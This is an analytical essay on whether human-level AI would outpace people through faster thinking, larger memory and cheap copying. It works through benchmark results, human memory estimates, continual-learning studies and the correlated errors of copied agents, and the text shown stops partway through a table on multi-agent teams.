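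Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes the model, and the estimate of three engineers for a year is his own. Nobody did the job by hand for comparison.

### Whether faster means more intelligent

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that merely runs faster than a human one. He thought even this would be formidable, since a prisoner who thought a million times as fast as the guards would have about 2,700 years of thinking time in each of their days and would surely find a way out. But he also imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He evidently expected not, although he allowed that a cleverly rewired dog's mind might be different. "Strong superhumanity" would require that kind of change, not just more speed.

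The example is convincing about dogs, but the combination argument starts with a mind that already matches people. A faster version of that mind could do whatever a person could do with more time, which is a lot. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* retells a story about the mathematician John von Neumann, who was asked a puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15, and the puzzle is how far the fly travels before they meet. The easy way is to notice that they meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. The hard way is to add up the ever-shorter trips, $12 \times (1 + \tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{25} + \dots) = 15$. In the story, von Neumann answers immediately. The questioner mistakes his speed for insight and assumes that he knew the trick, but von Neumann says that he simply summed the series.

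Speed is a poor substitute for insight when the possibilities multiply with each step. If every step of a problem offers ten choices and only one sequence works, a mind that tries sequences 10,000 times as fast can search just four steps further in the same time. A person who sees which choices are hopeless can search much further at an ordinary pace.

A simple model of repeated attempts covers both the dog and the mathematician. Suppose that a mind solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, that the attempts are independent, and that it recognises a correct answer when it finds one. After $k$ attempts it has succeeded with probability

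$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 19% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row represents a problem out of the machine's reach, like algebra for a dog. In the top row, each doubling of effort adds more than the last until success becomes likely, after which the gains shrink. Extra computation therefore helps most on problems that are hard for the machine but within its reach. It helps much less when the machine can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, since a correct answer among 32 attempts is of little use if nobody knows which it is.

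Existing models answer better when they get more computation per question. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ran GPT-6 Astra at several levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that governs how much work the model does before it answers. The average cost per task rose from $0.82 at the lowest level to $3.26 at the highest. At every level, no other model offered a higher score for the same money or less. Each more expensive level must therefore also score higher than the cheaper ones, though the gains may be small. On the simplest pessimistic assumption, each doubling of computation adds the same number of points, so gaining as many points again after a fourfold increase requires another fourfold increase.

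Speed can therefore lead to better answers. If a chip ran Astra four times as fast, the model could do roughly four times as much work on a question in the same time, which is about the difference in cost between its lowest and highest settings. How much this helps depends on how well the model uses the time. At their highest settings, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 overall, but Astra produced 27,000 tokens per task and Fable 78,000. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, also used more tokens than Astra and scored six points lower. On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, the fastest models are Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5, but the highest-scoring are Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5.

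### Time spent waiting

However fast a mind thinks, cement sets at the same rate and customers reply when they please. Suppose that a project takes a person 12 months, of which 30%, or 3.6 months, is waiting for the physical world or for other people. The other 8.4 months are thinking. A mind ten times as fast gets through the thinking in 0.84 months and finishes after 4.44, which is 2.7 times sooner. A mind that thought infinitely fast would still wait 3.6 months, and so would finish only 3.3 times sooner. The calculation is Amdahl's law again, with waiting in place of the steps that processors can't share. For a waiting share $w$ and a thinking speed $s$ times a person's, the gain is

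$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}.$$

| Share of project spent waiting | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Second Thoughts gives everyday examples of jobs that faster thinking wouldn't speed up. An assembly-line worker can't outpace the line, and a support agent can converse only as quickly as the customer. AI research is also limited, because training a leading model takes a lot of time and hardware however clever the researchers are. The same limit applies to the "speed explosion" that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, in which fast digital researchers design ever faster computers, because each new computer takes time to build.

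The limit holds only if the amount of waiting is fixed. A faster thinker might use its extra time to plan experiments more carefully and so need fewer of them. If it halved the waiting in the example to 1.8 months, it would finish in 2.64 months. That is a 4.5-fold speedup, more than infinite thinking speed would give with the waiting unchanged. It could also work on other projects while it waits. Each project would take just as long, but total output could approach ten times a person's. The gain in research depends on what holds research back. Second Thoughts leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI development. The low figure fits a field in which each advance has to wait for a lot of routine work, and the high one fits a field in which people keep missing breakthroughs that their existing data would support.

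### Slow or expensive at first

The first human-level AI might be slow, though Vinge called this far-fetched. He said a human-equivalent mind might be built on inadequate hardware if people accepted "an artificial being who was literally slow". But the software would probably take many false starts, so he expected the hardware to be much more powerful than the brain by the time anyone got the software right.

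That reply depends on developers having hardware to spare. Today's developers use extra computation to make their models better, and the result can be expensive. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis found that the cost per task at the highest setting rose by about 60%. Speed also costs extra. In February 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted that the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 would cost $225 per million output tokens for long prompts, six times the ordinary price. Genewein and colleagues also warn that more advanced AIs might need much more computation, and that a large share of useful work might require such AIs. The first system to match people could then be too expensive for all but a few organisations to run, and no faster than a person.

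Human-level AI probably wouldn't stay expensive to run. The best model can become more expensive while any given level of ability becomes cheaper. Genewein and colleagues put the fall in the compute cost of a fixed workload at fourfold a year. This combines hardware that gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year with programs that need about a third as much of it. They also cite two studies in which the price developers charge for a fixed score on standard tests fell even faster, by 5 to 10 times a year since 2023 in one and by an average of 13 times a year in the other. Part of that fall comes from price competition, which cannot go on indefinitely. If the first human-level AI cost a hundred times as much to run as a person, its cost would fall to that of a person in about 3.3 years at the fourfold rate and 1.8 years at the thirteenfold rate.

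Making AI cheaper doesn't always make it faster. Some savings come from hardware that does more in parallel, which may not reduce the time a single chain of thought takes. Others do reduce it, as when Astra reaches Fable's score with a third of the tokens. Better software can also speed up an existing model. The vLLM project, which develops open-source software for running models, claims to have delivered 230 tokens a second to each user of DeepSeek V3.2, more than four times what most providers report for the same model. Even so, an AI that matched people's work at a tenth of their pace would have no speed advantage at first, so any immediate lead over people would have to come from memory or copying.

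## Memory

A human-level AI that thought no faster than people could still be ahead of them if it remembered far more. But memory covers several abilities, and machines are not equally good at all of them. Working memory holds what a mind is using at the moment, such as the digits of a sum. Long-term knowledge is what the mind has learned and can recall later. A mind also needs to keep learning so that its knowledge grows and stays correct. Current AI systems can take in far more text at a time than a person can hold in mind, and they can recall facts from more fields than anyone could study. It is much less clear how well they learn from experience.

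Psychologists borrowed part of this division from computers. Loftus and Schooler (1985) describe a computer's working memory as flexible but small, which is why most computers have a separate store for information they are not using. They write that much research on the human mind assumes the mind has almost identical parts.

### What people hold in mind and remember

Psychologists usually put the capacity of human working memory at between four and seven items, but an item can be large, so the capacity is hard to state in bits. The letters F, B, I, C, I, A are six items to someone who sees no pattern in them, but two to someone who recognises FBI and CIA. *One Minute Every Moment*, an online essay, estimates the capacity in bits from the case of Andrea Muzii, who memorised a 630-digit number within five minutes. At 3.2 bits a digit, this suggests a working memory of at least 2,016 bits,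 which is only about 250 characters of plain text. But memory athletes train themselves to link digits to familiar images, so much of the number was probably in long-term memory by the end.

The usual estimate for long-term memory comes from *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986), which concluded that an adult remembers around a billion bits from experience. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short passages of music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were true/false or multiple choice, so even a vague memory would help. To allow for lucky guesses, the analysis often compared people who had studied the material with people who had never seen it. Landauer converted the difference in scores into bits and divided it by the time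 spent studying. The result was close to two bits a second for every kind of material.

The conversion into bits is the least obvious step. In one version, which Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) describe in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Landauer imagined that the brain stores each picture as a random code. If a code has $b$ bits and a person has already seen $n$ pictures, a new picture will match an old code by accident with a probability of

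$$1 - (1 - 2^{-b})^n \approx \frac{n}{2^b}.$$

With 14-bit codes and 1,600 stored pictures, a new picture's code would match a stored one by chance about one time in ten. The rate at which people wrongly "recognise" new pictures therefore indicates how long the codes would have to be. Landauer estimated 10 to 14 bits per item, and later experiments with adults and children gave results within that range.

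At two bits a second, 70 years of 16-hour days would add up to about three billion bits. People forget some of this, and most of the loss comes soon after learning. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much time he saved when he relearned them later. *100 Years of Forgetting* (Rubin and Wenzel, 1996) recounts that the savings fell rapidly at first and then levelled off. Landauer's estimate of a billion bits is 125 megabytes, or about 20 million words of plain text. Merkle considers the estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten.

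Counting the brain's parts gives much higher figures. Merkle cites estimates of $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, the connections between neurons, so even one bit per synapse would be at least 10,000 times Landauer's figure. The two kinds of estimate measure different things, as Landauer (1988) stressed in the title of a reply to a critique, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

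Comparisons with machines also need to distinguish hardware from knowledge. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, has eight billion weights. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up 128 billion bits, more than a hundred times Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers. But this compares the machine's hardware with the person's knowledge. In hardware, the brain is ahead, with over a thousand times as many synapses as the model has weights. It is fairer to compare what each can recall, and there the machine is ahead. Genewein and colleagues point out that current systems have memorised large parts of the internet, and they doubt that this is anywhere near the technological limit.

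### Where a language model keeps information

A language model can draw on information from its weights, its context window or an external store, and each source fails in a different way.

Developers write to the **weights** through training. The model predicts the next token of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the weights contain a vast number of facts, but each fact is spread over many weights, with no index. The only way to read a fact is to run the model, which passes the question through the layers of weights to produce a probability for each possible next token.

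This process produces a fluent answer whether or not the model ever learned the fact, so the model can make up an answer when it has a gap in its knowledge. Suppose a model has learned 60 of 100 facts and answers all 100 questions with equal confidence, while a person knows 20 and admits ignorance of the rest. The model gives three times as many correct answers, but two in five of its answers are false and the user can't tell which. Broad knowledge is worth much less when the model can't reliably detect its gaps. In the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 did much better on general knowledge than on retrieval from long-term memory.

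Knowledge in the weights also goes out of date. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers update deployed models every few weeks or months, not after each conversation. A user who corrects a model's mistake on Monday may therefore see the same mistake in a new conversation on Tuesday.

Text written to the **context window** is available to the model immediately. The model computes a set of internal values for each token and keeps them while it works. When it produces a new token, it compares its current state with the values for the earlier tokens and draws most heavily on those that match best, a process called attention. A window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, and the model can quote from any part of it. That is far more than the few items human working memory can hold, although text in the window is more like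 papers spread out on a desk than thoughts held in mind, because the model can still overlook some of it. The window can also fill up, and its contents are lost when the session ends unless a program saves them.

**Outside stores** include files, databases and the web. A person or the model saves text, and a search later copies selected passages into the context window. The store can be as large as anyone is willing to pay for. But a lesson is lost if the model never wrote it down or if the search misses it. A note may also be out of date, or the model may read the right note and still do the wrong thing. People use notes and search engines too, which matters for the later comparison between an AI and a human with such tools.

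### What happens as the window fills

A large context window is useful only if the model can find what matters in it. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document was at the beginning or end of the stack and worse when it was in the middle. Those models are now obsolete, and their windows were far smaller than today's.

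A newer experiment suggests that it can be better to leave most of the material outside the prompt. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text-based games with hidden rules and had AI systems play each one several times. In one set-up, the prompt contained the complete record of earlier rounds. In another, a program called OpenCode gave the model access to files and let it decide when to look back at earlier rounds. Claude Opus 5's best scores averaged 60.9 with the full record in its prompt and 74.5 with OpenCode. Kimi K3's averaged 63.3 and 68.5, and it used 56% fewer input tokens with OpenCode. OpenCode also let the models run calculations and check their plans before acting, so memory wasn't the only difference between the set-ups.

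Long tasks are harder to interpret. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) includes chains of email tasks, in which a model might create a label, rename it and then apply it to a particular message. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's successful attempts, and then ran it on chains of up to ten steps with everything it had done so far in the same conversation. Its success rate fell steeply as the chains got longer, which the paper links to the growing record and to cues that lay further and further back. But a longer chain also offers more chances to fail. If a model succeeds at each step with probability $q$, it completes $n$ steps with probability $q^n$, so it is possible to work out the $q$ that each result implies:

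| Steps in the chain | Chains completed | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 40% | 74% |
| 5 | 20% | 72% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 76% |

The model did no worse per step on long chains than on short ones, so its falling success rate is not evidence that its memory failed. The per-step result doesn't prove that its memory held up, though, because the steps may have differed in difficulty.

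### Learning after training

Continual learning means learning new things after training without losing earlier skills. People do it all the time, although they also forget. It is difficult for a neural network because the same weights are used for old and new skills, so changing them to improve one skill can ruin another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. To measure it, they train a model on several tasks in turn. For every task except the last, they subtract the model's score just after learning that task from its score at the end of training, then average the differences. If a model scored 70% and 60% on two tasks just after learning each one, then 50% and 64% on them after learning a third, the result would be −8 points.

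Larger models may not have less trouble with this. *CLaaS* (2026) reports that forgetting gets worse as language models grow, but *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the study behind this claim covered only models with one to seven billion weights. The latter survey also describes several remedies. Mixing a small share of the original data into the new training kept losses close to negligible in models with 405 million and 10 billion weights. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts instead of from fixed examples, tends to cause less forgetting. Some apparent forgetting is also recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but no longer tends to apply it to the old task.

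None of these remedies works in every situation. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B. Two leave the weights unchanged and keep rewriting the model's instructions. Others change the weights by reinforcement learning or self-distillation. In self-distillation, the model is trained on new material, with an earlier version of it used as a teacher to keep its answers from drifting too far.

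| What changed | Method that coped | Method that struggled |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated tasks, one after another | Self-distillation finished at or above its starting level on all three | Rewriting the instructions gained almost 40% on finance questions, then lost nearly all of it while learning biology |
| Facts on Wikipedia, month by month | Reinforcement learning improved on changed facts without a matching loss on unchanged ones | Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell by half |
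| Share prices after company reports, year by year | Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on future years, where guessing gives 50% | Reinforcement learning lost accuracy |

Self-distillation worked well when the model had to preserve what it knew, but poorly when it had to replace a few facts. The paper uses the term "catastrophic memorizing" for the opposite of catastrophic forgetting, when a model keeps a belief it should revise. Larger models might behave differently, but the tests show why continual learning requires recognising which beliefs a new fact overturns as well as retaining existing knowledge.

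Developers have partly avoided the problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged. Hou and colleagues describe a shift towards external memory, libraries of reusable skills, and rules that the system revises as it works. Notes in a file stay the same unless they are edited, so a system that learns this way can't suffer the usual kind of catastrophic forgetting. How well it learns then depends on what it writes down and how it uses those notes.

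### Learning on the job

Such notes can help a great deal. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo et al., 2026) tested 20 models in 18 simulated applications. Each model did a series of tasks twice, once with its notes intact and once with the notes wiped after every task. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 25 out of 100 without its notes and 74 with them. The weakest models gained almost nothing (Qwen3.5-9B went from 0.5 to 0.9), which suggests that a system needs a fair amount of ability before memory helps.

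The researchers also changed each application without warning, for example by moving a folder of deliveries while leaving the delivery policy as it was. A good learner would correct the folder's location in its notes and keep the policy. After the first task that a change affected, GPT-6.1 Sol had recorded only 25% of the necessary updates, and no model had recorded more than 38%. GPT-6.1 Sol's average score on those tasks was 39, barely half its usual level. Most of the better models later corrected their notes, often within a few tasks. A new employee might also need a few tasks to work out what had changed, so the result shows that the models update slowly, not that they can't learn. GPT-6 Astra graded the notes, so the figures depend on its accuracy.

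*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses assignments closer to professional work. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks for 89 occupational roles. Each task has five levels that build on one another. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's coding program Claude Code, cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These scores understate how often it passed the levels it attempted, because a system that fails one level cannot try the next. A system that passed 75% of the levels it reached would get similar scores, clearing about 46% of all levels and finishing about 24% of the tasks. A person new to one of these professions would also fail some levels. The exam doesn't separate learning from skill, because a system may fail the fourth level either by forgetting something from the second or because the work is too hard for it.

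Li and colleagues' games separate the two better. Their rules are new and often perverse. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. An AI cannot know these rules from its training, so it has to learn them by playing. Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game. The table gives each player's best score, average score, and rise in score per round.

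| Player | Best score | Average score | Rise per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |

The top students reached higher peaks than any AI, as Li and colleagues emphasise, but "top student" means whoever did best in each game out of more than 20 people, so these results don't come from any one person. All three AI systems in the table beat the average of the top five students on every measure, so they presumably beat the typical student by more. But Claude Opus 5 didn't improve at all when earlier rounds were wiped from its memory, because it learned only through the text it kept.

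The students varied their play more than the AI systems did, and after a bad round they set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the AI systems. The AI systems more often settled for a strategy that partly worked. In one run, Claude Opus 5 failed a few times to make a valuable gem, concluded that it was impossible, and kept repeating the recipes it already had. *EdgeBench* (2026), which gave five models up to 12 hours to learn from feedback, found a similar difference between strong and weak AI systems. The stronger ones kept their best solution so far and changed one thing at a time, while the weaker ones often made several unrelated changes at once.

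A system that plays five or ten rounds of a text game can keep everything that happened easily accessible, but after five years in a job it would have to choose what to keep. Models have trouble keeping their notes up to date, which suggests that this would be harder for them.

### Whether more memory makes better thinking

A system that knows many fields can connect them. Twenty fields form 190 pairs, and a researcher who has mastered two fields covers only one pair. A system that knows both fields in a pair has a chance of noticing when a solution in one would answer a question in the other. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that propose new uses for existing drugs, where it would clearly help to know both a drug's chemistry and the biology of a disease it hasn't been tried on. However, they cite this work to show what large AI runs can already do, and it doesn't show how much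 of the success came from breadth of knowledge. A model with two facts stored in its weights may not combine them unless something in the question calls for both.

Other evidence suggests that people think well partly because they forget. The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria described the most famous case in *The Mind of a Mnemonist*. Solomon Shereshevsky could repeat long lists years after learning them, but he found faces hard to recognise because they looked different with every change of expression. Luria once gave him a table of numbers in which each row started one higher than the row above. Shereshevsky memorised it by his usual elaborate method and never noticed the pattern. However, he was only one man, and he had unusually strong synaesthesia, so a word or a voice filled his mind with vivid images that may have distracted him more than the amount he remembered.

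Ordinary forgetting is selective in a useful way. Former students of a psychology course forget names faster than concepts, and their knowledge of research methods hardly fades over the years. Some psychologists argue that human memory keeps the information a person is most likely to need easiest to recall. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that everything an adult knows about English, from its sounds to the meanings of 40,000 words and idioms, comes to about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes. Grammar accounts for less than a thousand of those bits. This rough estimate suggests that people can say an unlimited number of things with quite a small store of knowledge.

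Machine learning shows more clearly how too much memory can do harm. A neural network with enough room to memorise its training examples can get every one of them right and still do badly on new ones. Developers therefore often shrink every weight slightly towards zero during training, which gradually removes details that the examples don't keep reinforcing. This fits with Landauer's speculation that people recall facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more capacity than it needs for what they remember. If he is right, filling the unused capacity with more facts might make recall less flexible.

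Forgetting does not always help, though. Some of the methods that Li and colleagues tested condense each round into lessons and discard the details. None of these methods did as well as keeping the full record with Kimi K3, but two did better with Claude Opus 5. When condensing failed, it was often because the system had drawn a firm rule from very little evidence. After one failed combination of ingredients in the gem game, a run of Claude Opus 5 added an instruction to avoid many other combinations, including one that would have worked. The original record could have shown it how weak the evidence for that instruction was.

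A machine can work from a short list of lessons and also keep the complete record in a file. Li and colleagues propose linking each rule to the events behind it. A person who has forgotten the details of an experience can't go back to them when the lesson turns out to be wrong. Ignoring irrelevant detail at the right moment helps thinking, and a system can do that without deleting the detail. Current systems are not very good at judging what is relevant, but the extra storage is not in itself a disadvantage.

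### Storage and learning in premise 2

Premise 2 holds for storage. Machines can keep more text than any person could remember and copy it word for word, and their context windows are vastly larger than human working memory. The premise is less secure for recall from the weights, where a model can mix true facts with invented ones. The evidence doesn't show that machines have a general advantage over people in learning from experience. The best AI systems seem to learn a short game faster than most students, but they are slow to revise what they have written down, and changing their weights can damage what they already know.

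This weakness is mainly a problem for premise 1. An AI that couldn't learn a job over months wouldn't be human-level on the every-task reading. An AI that satisfied premise 1 would therefore learn at least as well as people do, and its large store of facts would be an added advantage if it still had them. Whether it did would depend on how it learned. An AI that learned by keeping better notes would lose none of its old knowledge, but one that had to constantly rewrite its weights might lose some with every new lesson, and its memory could become more like a person's.

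## Copying and shared learning

A person who has learned French can pass it on only by teaching it. Writing in Scientific American, Kurzweil expected machines to download one another's learning instead, until they knew everything that people know and everything that any machine had learned. An AI could have this advantage even if it thought no faster and remembered no more than a person.

In his 2012 survey, Sotala sorted the possible advantages of digital minds into four groups:

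- Hardware: more serial speed, more parallel power and more memory.
- Self-improvement: better algorithms, new mental modules, and motivation that never flags.
- Co-operation: copying, perfect co-operation, clearer communication and the transfer of skills.
- Human handicaps: biases in human reasoning that a digital mind might lack.

Copying belongs to the third group and supports the rest of it. Copies that share the same concepts should misunderstand each other less than people do. Large human groups suffer from shirking because each member's contribution makes so little difference, but copies that share a goal, and don't mind being deleted as long as others survive, would have no reason to shirk. Copying a digital mind is also cheaper than raising a child, since it costs only the hardware to run the copy. Raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years,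 by the figures Sotala cites.

Sotala adds that most of these advantages require minds that are easy to understand and modify. A machine could share its knowledge of French without copying the rest of its mind only if that knowledge were stored separately. In a review of the survey published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the reviewer doubts that perfect co-operation would come easily, because some self-interest might be useful to any very intelligent machine.

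### How machines pass on what they learn

The simplest method is to copy all the weights. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could send the 128 billion bits of Qwen3-8B's weights in about two minutes. The copy has every skill of the original, including skills that nobody has noticed. But a machine that replaces its own weights with those of a model that knows French loses whatever its own weights held, such as the Portuguese it learned last month.

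A second method lets many copies learn different things and pool the results. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, describes thousands of identical agents that study thousands of different datasets and average their weight changes. If copy $i$ wants to change the shared weights $w$ by $\Delta_i$, all $n$ copies move to

$$w + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i.$$

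Developers already train large models in roughly this way, and Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

Averaging works best when the copies do it after every small step. Suppose a weight stands at 0.50, and a year of training on French would move it to 0.58 in one copy, while a year on chemistry would move it to 0.42 in another. If the copies average only at the end of the year, the weight returns to 0.50 and may suit neither subject. If they average after every step, each step builds on what both have learned so far, and training can move toward weights that suit both subjects. The copies must also have the same design, so the method cannot connect models from rival companies.

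In an abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton calls digital systems "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, an interview excerpt on CEOInterviews, illustrates this with copies that have a trillion connections and exchange about a trillion bits each time they average their connection strengths. At Landauer's estimate of two bits a second, a student keeps about 7,200 bits from an hour's lesson. But the trillion bits measure the size of the message, which would be the same if the copies had learned almost nothing. The gain is that a thousand copies can study a thousand times as much material as one in the same period.

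Today's chatbots benefit from shared learning mainly during training, because their weights are then fixed until the next update. Between updates, one copy can pass a lesson to the others only through shared notes, much as people do.

The third method is distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The two models can have different designs, and the student needs no access to the teacher's weights. Hinton compares distillation to education, which he calls slow and painful. The student learns only what the examples show, and it may learn the teacher's mistakes. It can also miss the reasons for an action. For example, a model trained on recordings of people opening safes might learn to dial confidently without learning that those people knew the combination.

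Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained naively on their own output stop improving and can degenerate. But they also point to AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from its own play. AlphaZero searched through possible moves before choosing one, so it played better than it would have on unaided judgement, and the next version learned from those better games. Distillation can therefore produce a system better than its teacher if something, such as search or a reliable test, improves the examples first.

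### How many copies a developer could run

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), estimates how much human work OpenAI's chips could do with GPT-5. It starts from the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips for running models. At realistic efficiency, these would do about $10^{25}$ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives between 17 and 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures suggest the lower end of that range. Four billion ChatGPT messages a day, at 4,000 tokens each, make 16 trillion tokens, and paying developers add another 4 trillion, for a total of 20 trillion. The estimate uses 19 trillion.

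DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes 78 tokens a second, so producing that output would take about 2.8 million copies running around the clock. A "copy" here means a separate conversation or task, since one set of weights on a group of chips can serve many at once.

Turning tokens into workers is harder, and the answer varies enormously with the method:

| What equals one person | Assumption | Digital workers |
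|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of human thought | 240,000 tokens | 79 million |
| Eight hours of programming tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| One brain's computing power | $10^{15}$ operations a second | about 100,000 |

The figure of 240,000 tokens assumes that people think at 380 words a minute and that a GPT-5 token is worth a token of human thought. The programming figure is based on how many tokens GPT-5 used on tasks set by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Epoch AI combines the two methods to get a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

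A cruder calculation gives a similar answer. *Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, estimates that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, counting only tasks that models can already solve. At that rate, 480,000 chips running for 24 hours would do 23 million hours of work, or 2.9 million eight-hour days.

OpenAI still didn't have millions of human-level workers, because there were many jobs that GPT-5 couldn't do at all. The first human-level AI might also need much more computation per day of work. If it needed a hundred times as much as GPT-5, the same chips would supply the equivalent of 70,000 people, and if it needed ten thousand times as much, only 700. These numbers would probably grow. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a thirteenfold yearly fall in prices, and at that rate a fixed budget buys nearly twice as many copies every three months.

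### The case for a superintelligent collective

Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than it could at first. They find it hard to argue that this would not be superintelligence, even if each system stayed at human level. Bostrom calls the same idea collective superintelligence.

The numbers make their view plausible. Their superintelligence must outperform a group of 30,000 experts, who would do 300,000 years of work in a decade. Seven million digital workers could match that in about 16 days if they were equally able and could divide the work perfectly.

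The work is unlikely to divide perfectly among copies, so the speed of each copy matters. If one discovery has to come before the next can begin, a million slow copies would spend most of their time waiting. A developer could run fewer copies faster, but running millions of copies a thousand times faster would take roughly a thousand times the computation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better programs as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. If that growth continued, a thousandfold increase would take about three years.

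Ability is a bigger problem. Human-level AI by their definition matches only the median person on most tasks, while the group it is compared with consists of experts. A million people with median mathematical ability would probably not produce the work of one great mathematician, however they divided the work. The case for collective superintelligence is much stronger when the copied AI is already an expert. Copying then has an advantage over hiring, because a company could train one excellent specialist AI and run as many copies as the work required.

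Genewein and colleagues also expect copies to be easier to manage than people. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management. But if a million copies each sent a 100-word report, the reports would total about 133 million tokens, far more than a million-token context window can hold. The chief executive would need summaries or deputies, and either could leave out something important.

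### Shared errors

Groups of people often make better decisions than individuals because their members make different mistakes. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will be right only 60% of the time.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, express this as an effective team size. For $N$ agents whose answers have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, it is

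$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

| Correlation | 5 agents | 30 agents | 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

With even a modest fixed correlation, a million copies voting on a question are worth only ten independent voters.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of 1 to 30 copies, mostly of small open models. Each copy answered alone, then revised its answer twice after seeing what the others had written. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 debating copies had an effective size of about 1.2. On mathematical word problems, their effective size was 1.8, compared with about 6 when the copies revised without seeing one another's answers. Because agreement does no harm when every copy is right, the researchers also measured whether the copies were right and wrong on the same questions.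 By that measure, too, extra copies soon stopped adding anything.

Most of the apparent benefit of debate came from having each copy reconsider its own answer. When the researchers showed each copy its own earlier answer instead of the other copies' answers, accuracy rose by up to 18 percentage points, and accuracy with real debate was always within 3 points of this control.

Mixing different models helped more. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, only teams that combined three model families exceeded the ceiling. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that, across seven benchmarks, two diverse agents could match or beat 16 identical ones.

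A developer can give copies different instructions, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much this makes up for their having the same weights.

### Dividing the work

Shared errors matter less when copies do different jobs instead of voting on the same question. A million copies can translate a million documents, although a mistake in one translation may turn up in thousands of others.

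*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams in 260 configurations. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to work through a task step by step. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, and organised the teams in four ways, from agents working separately to agents under a co-ordinator. The table gives average scores for five of the tasks.

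| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
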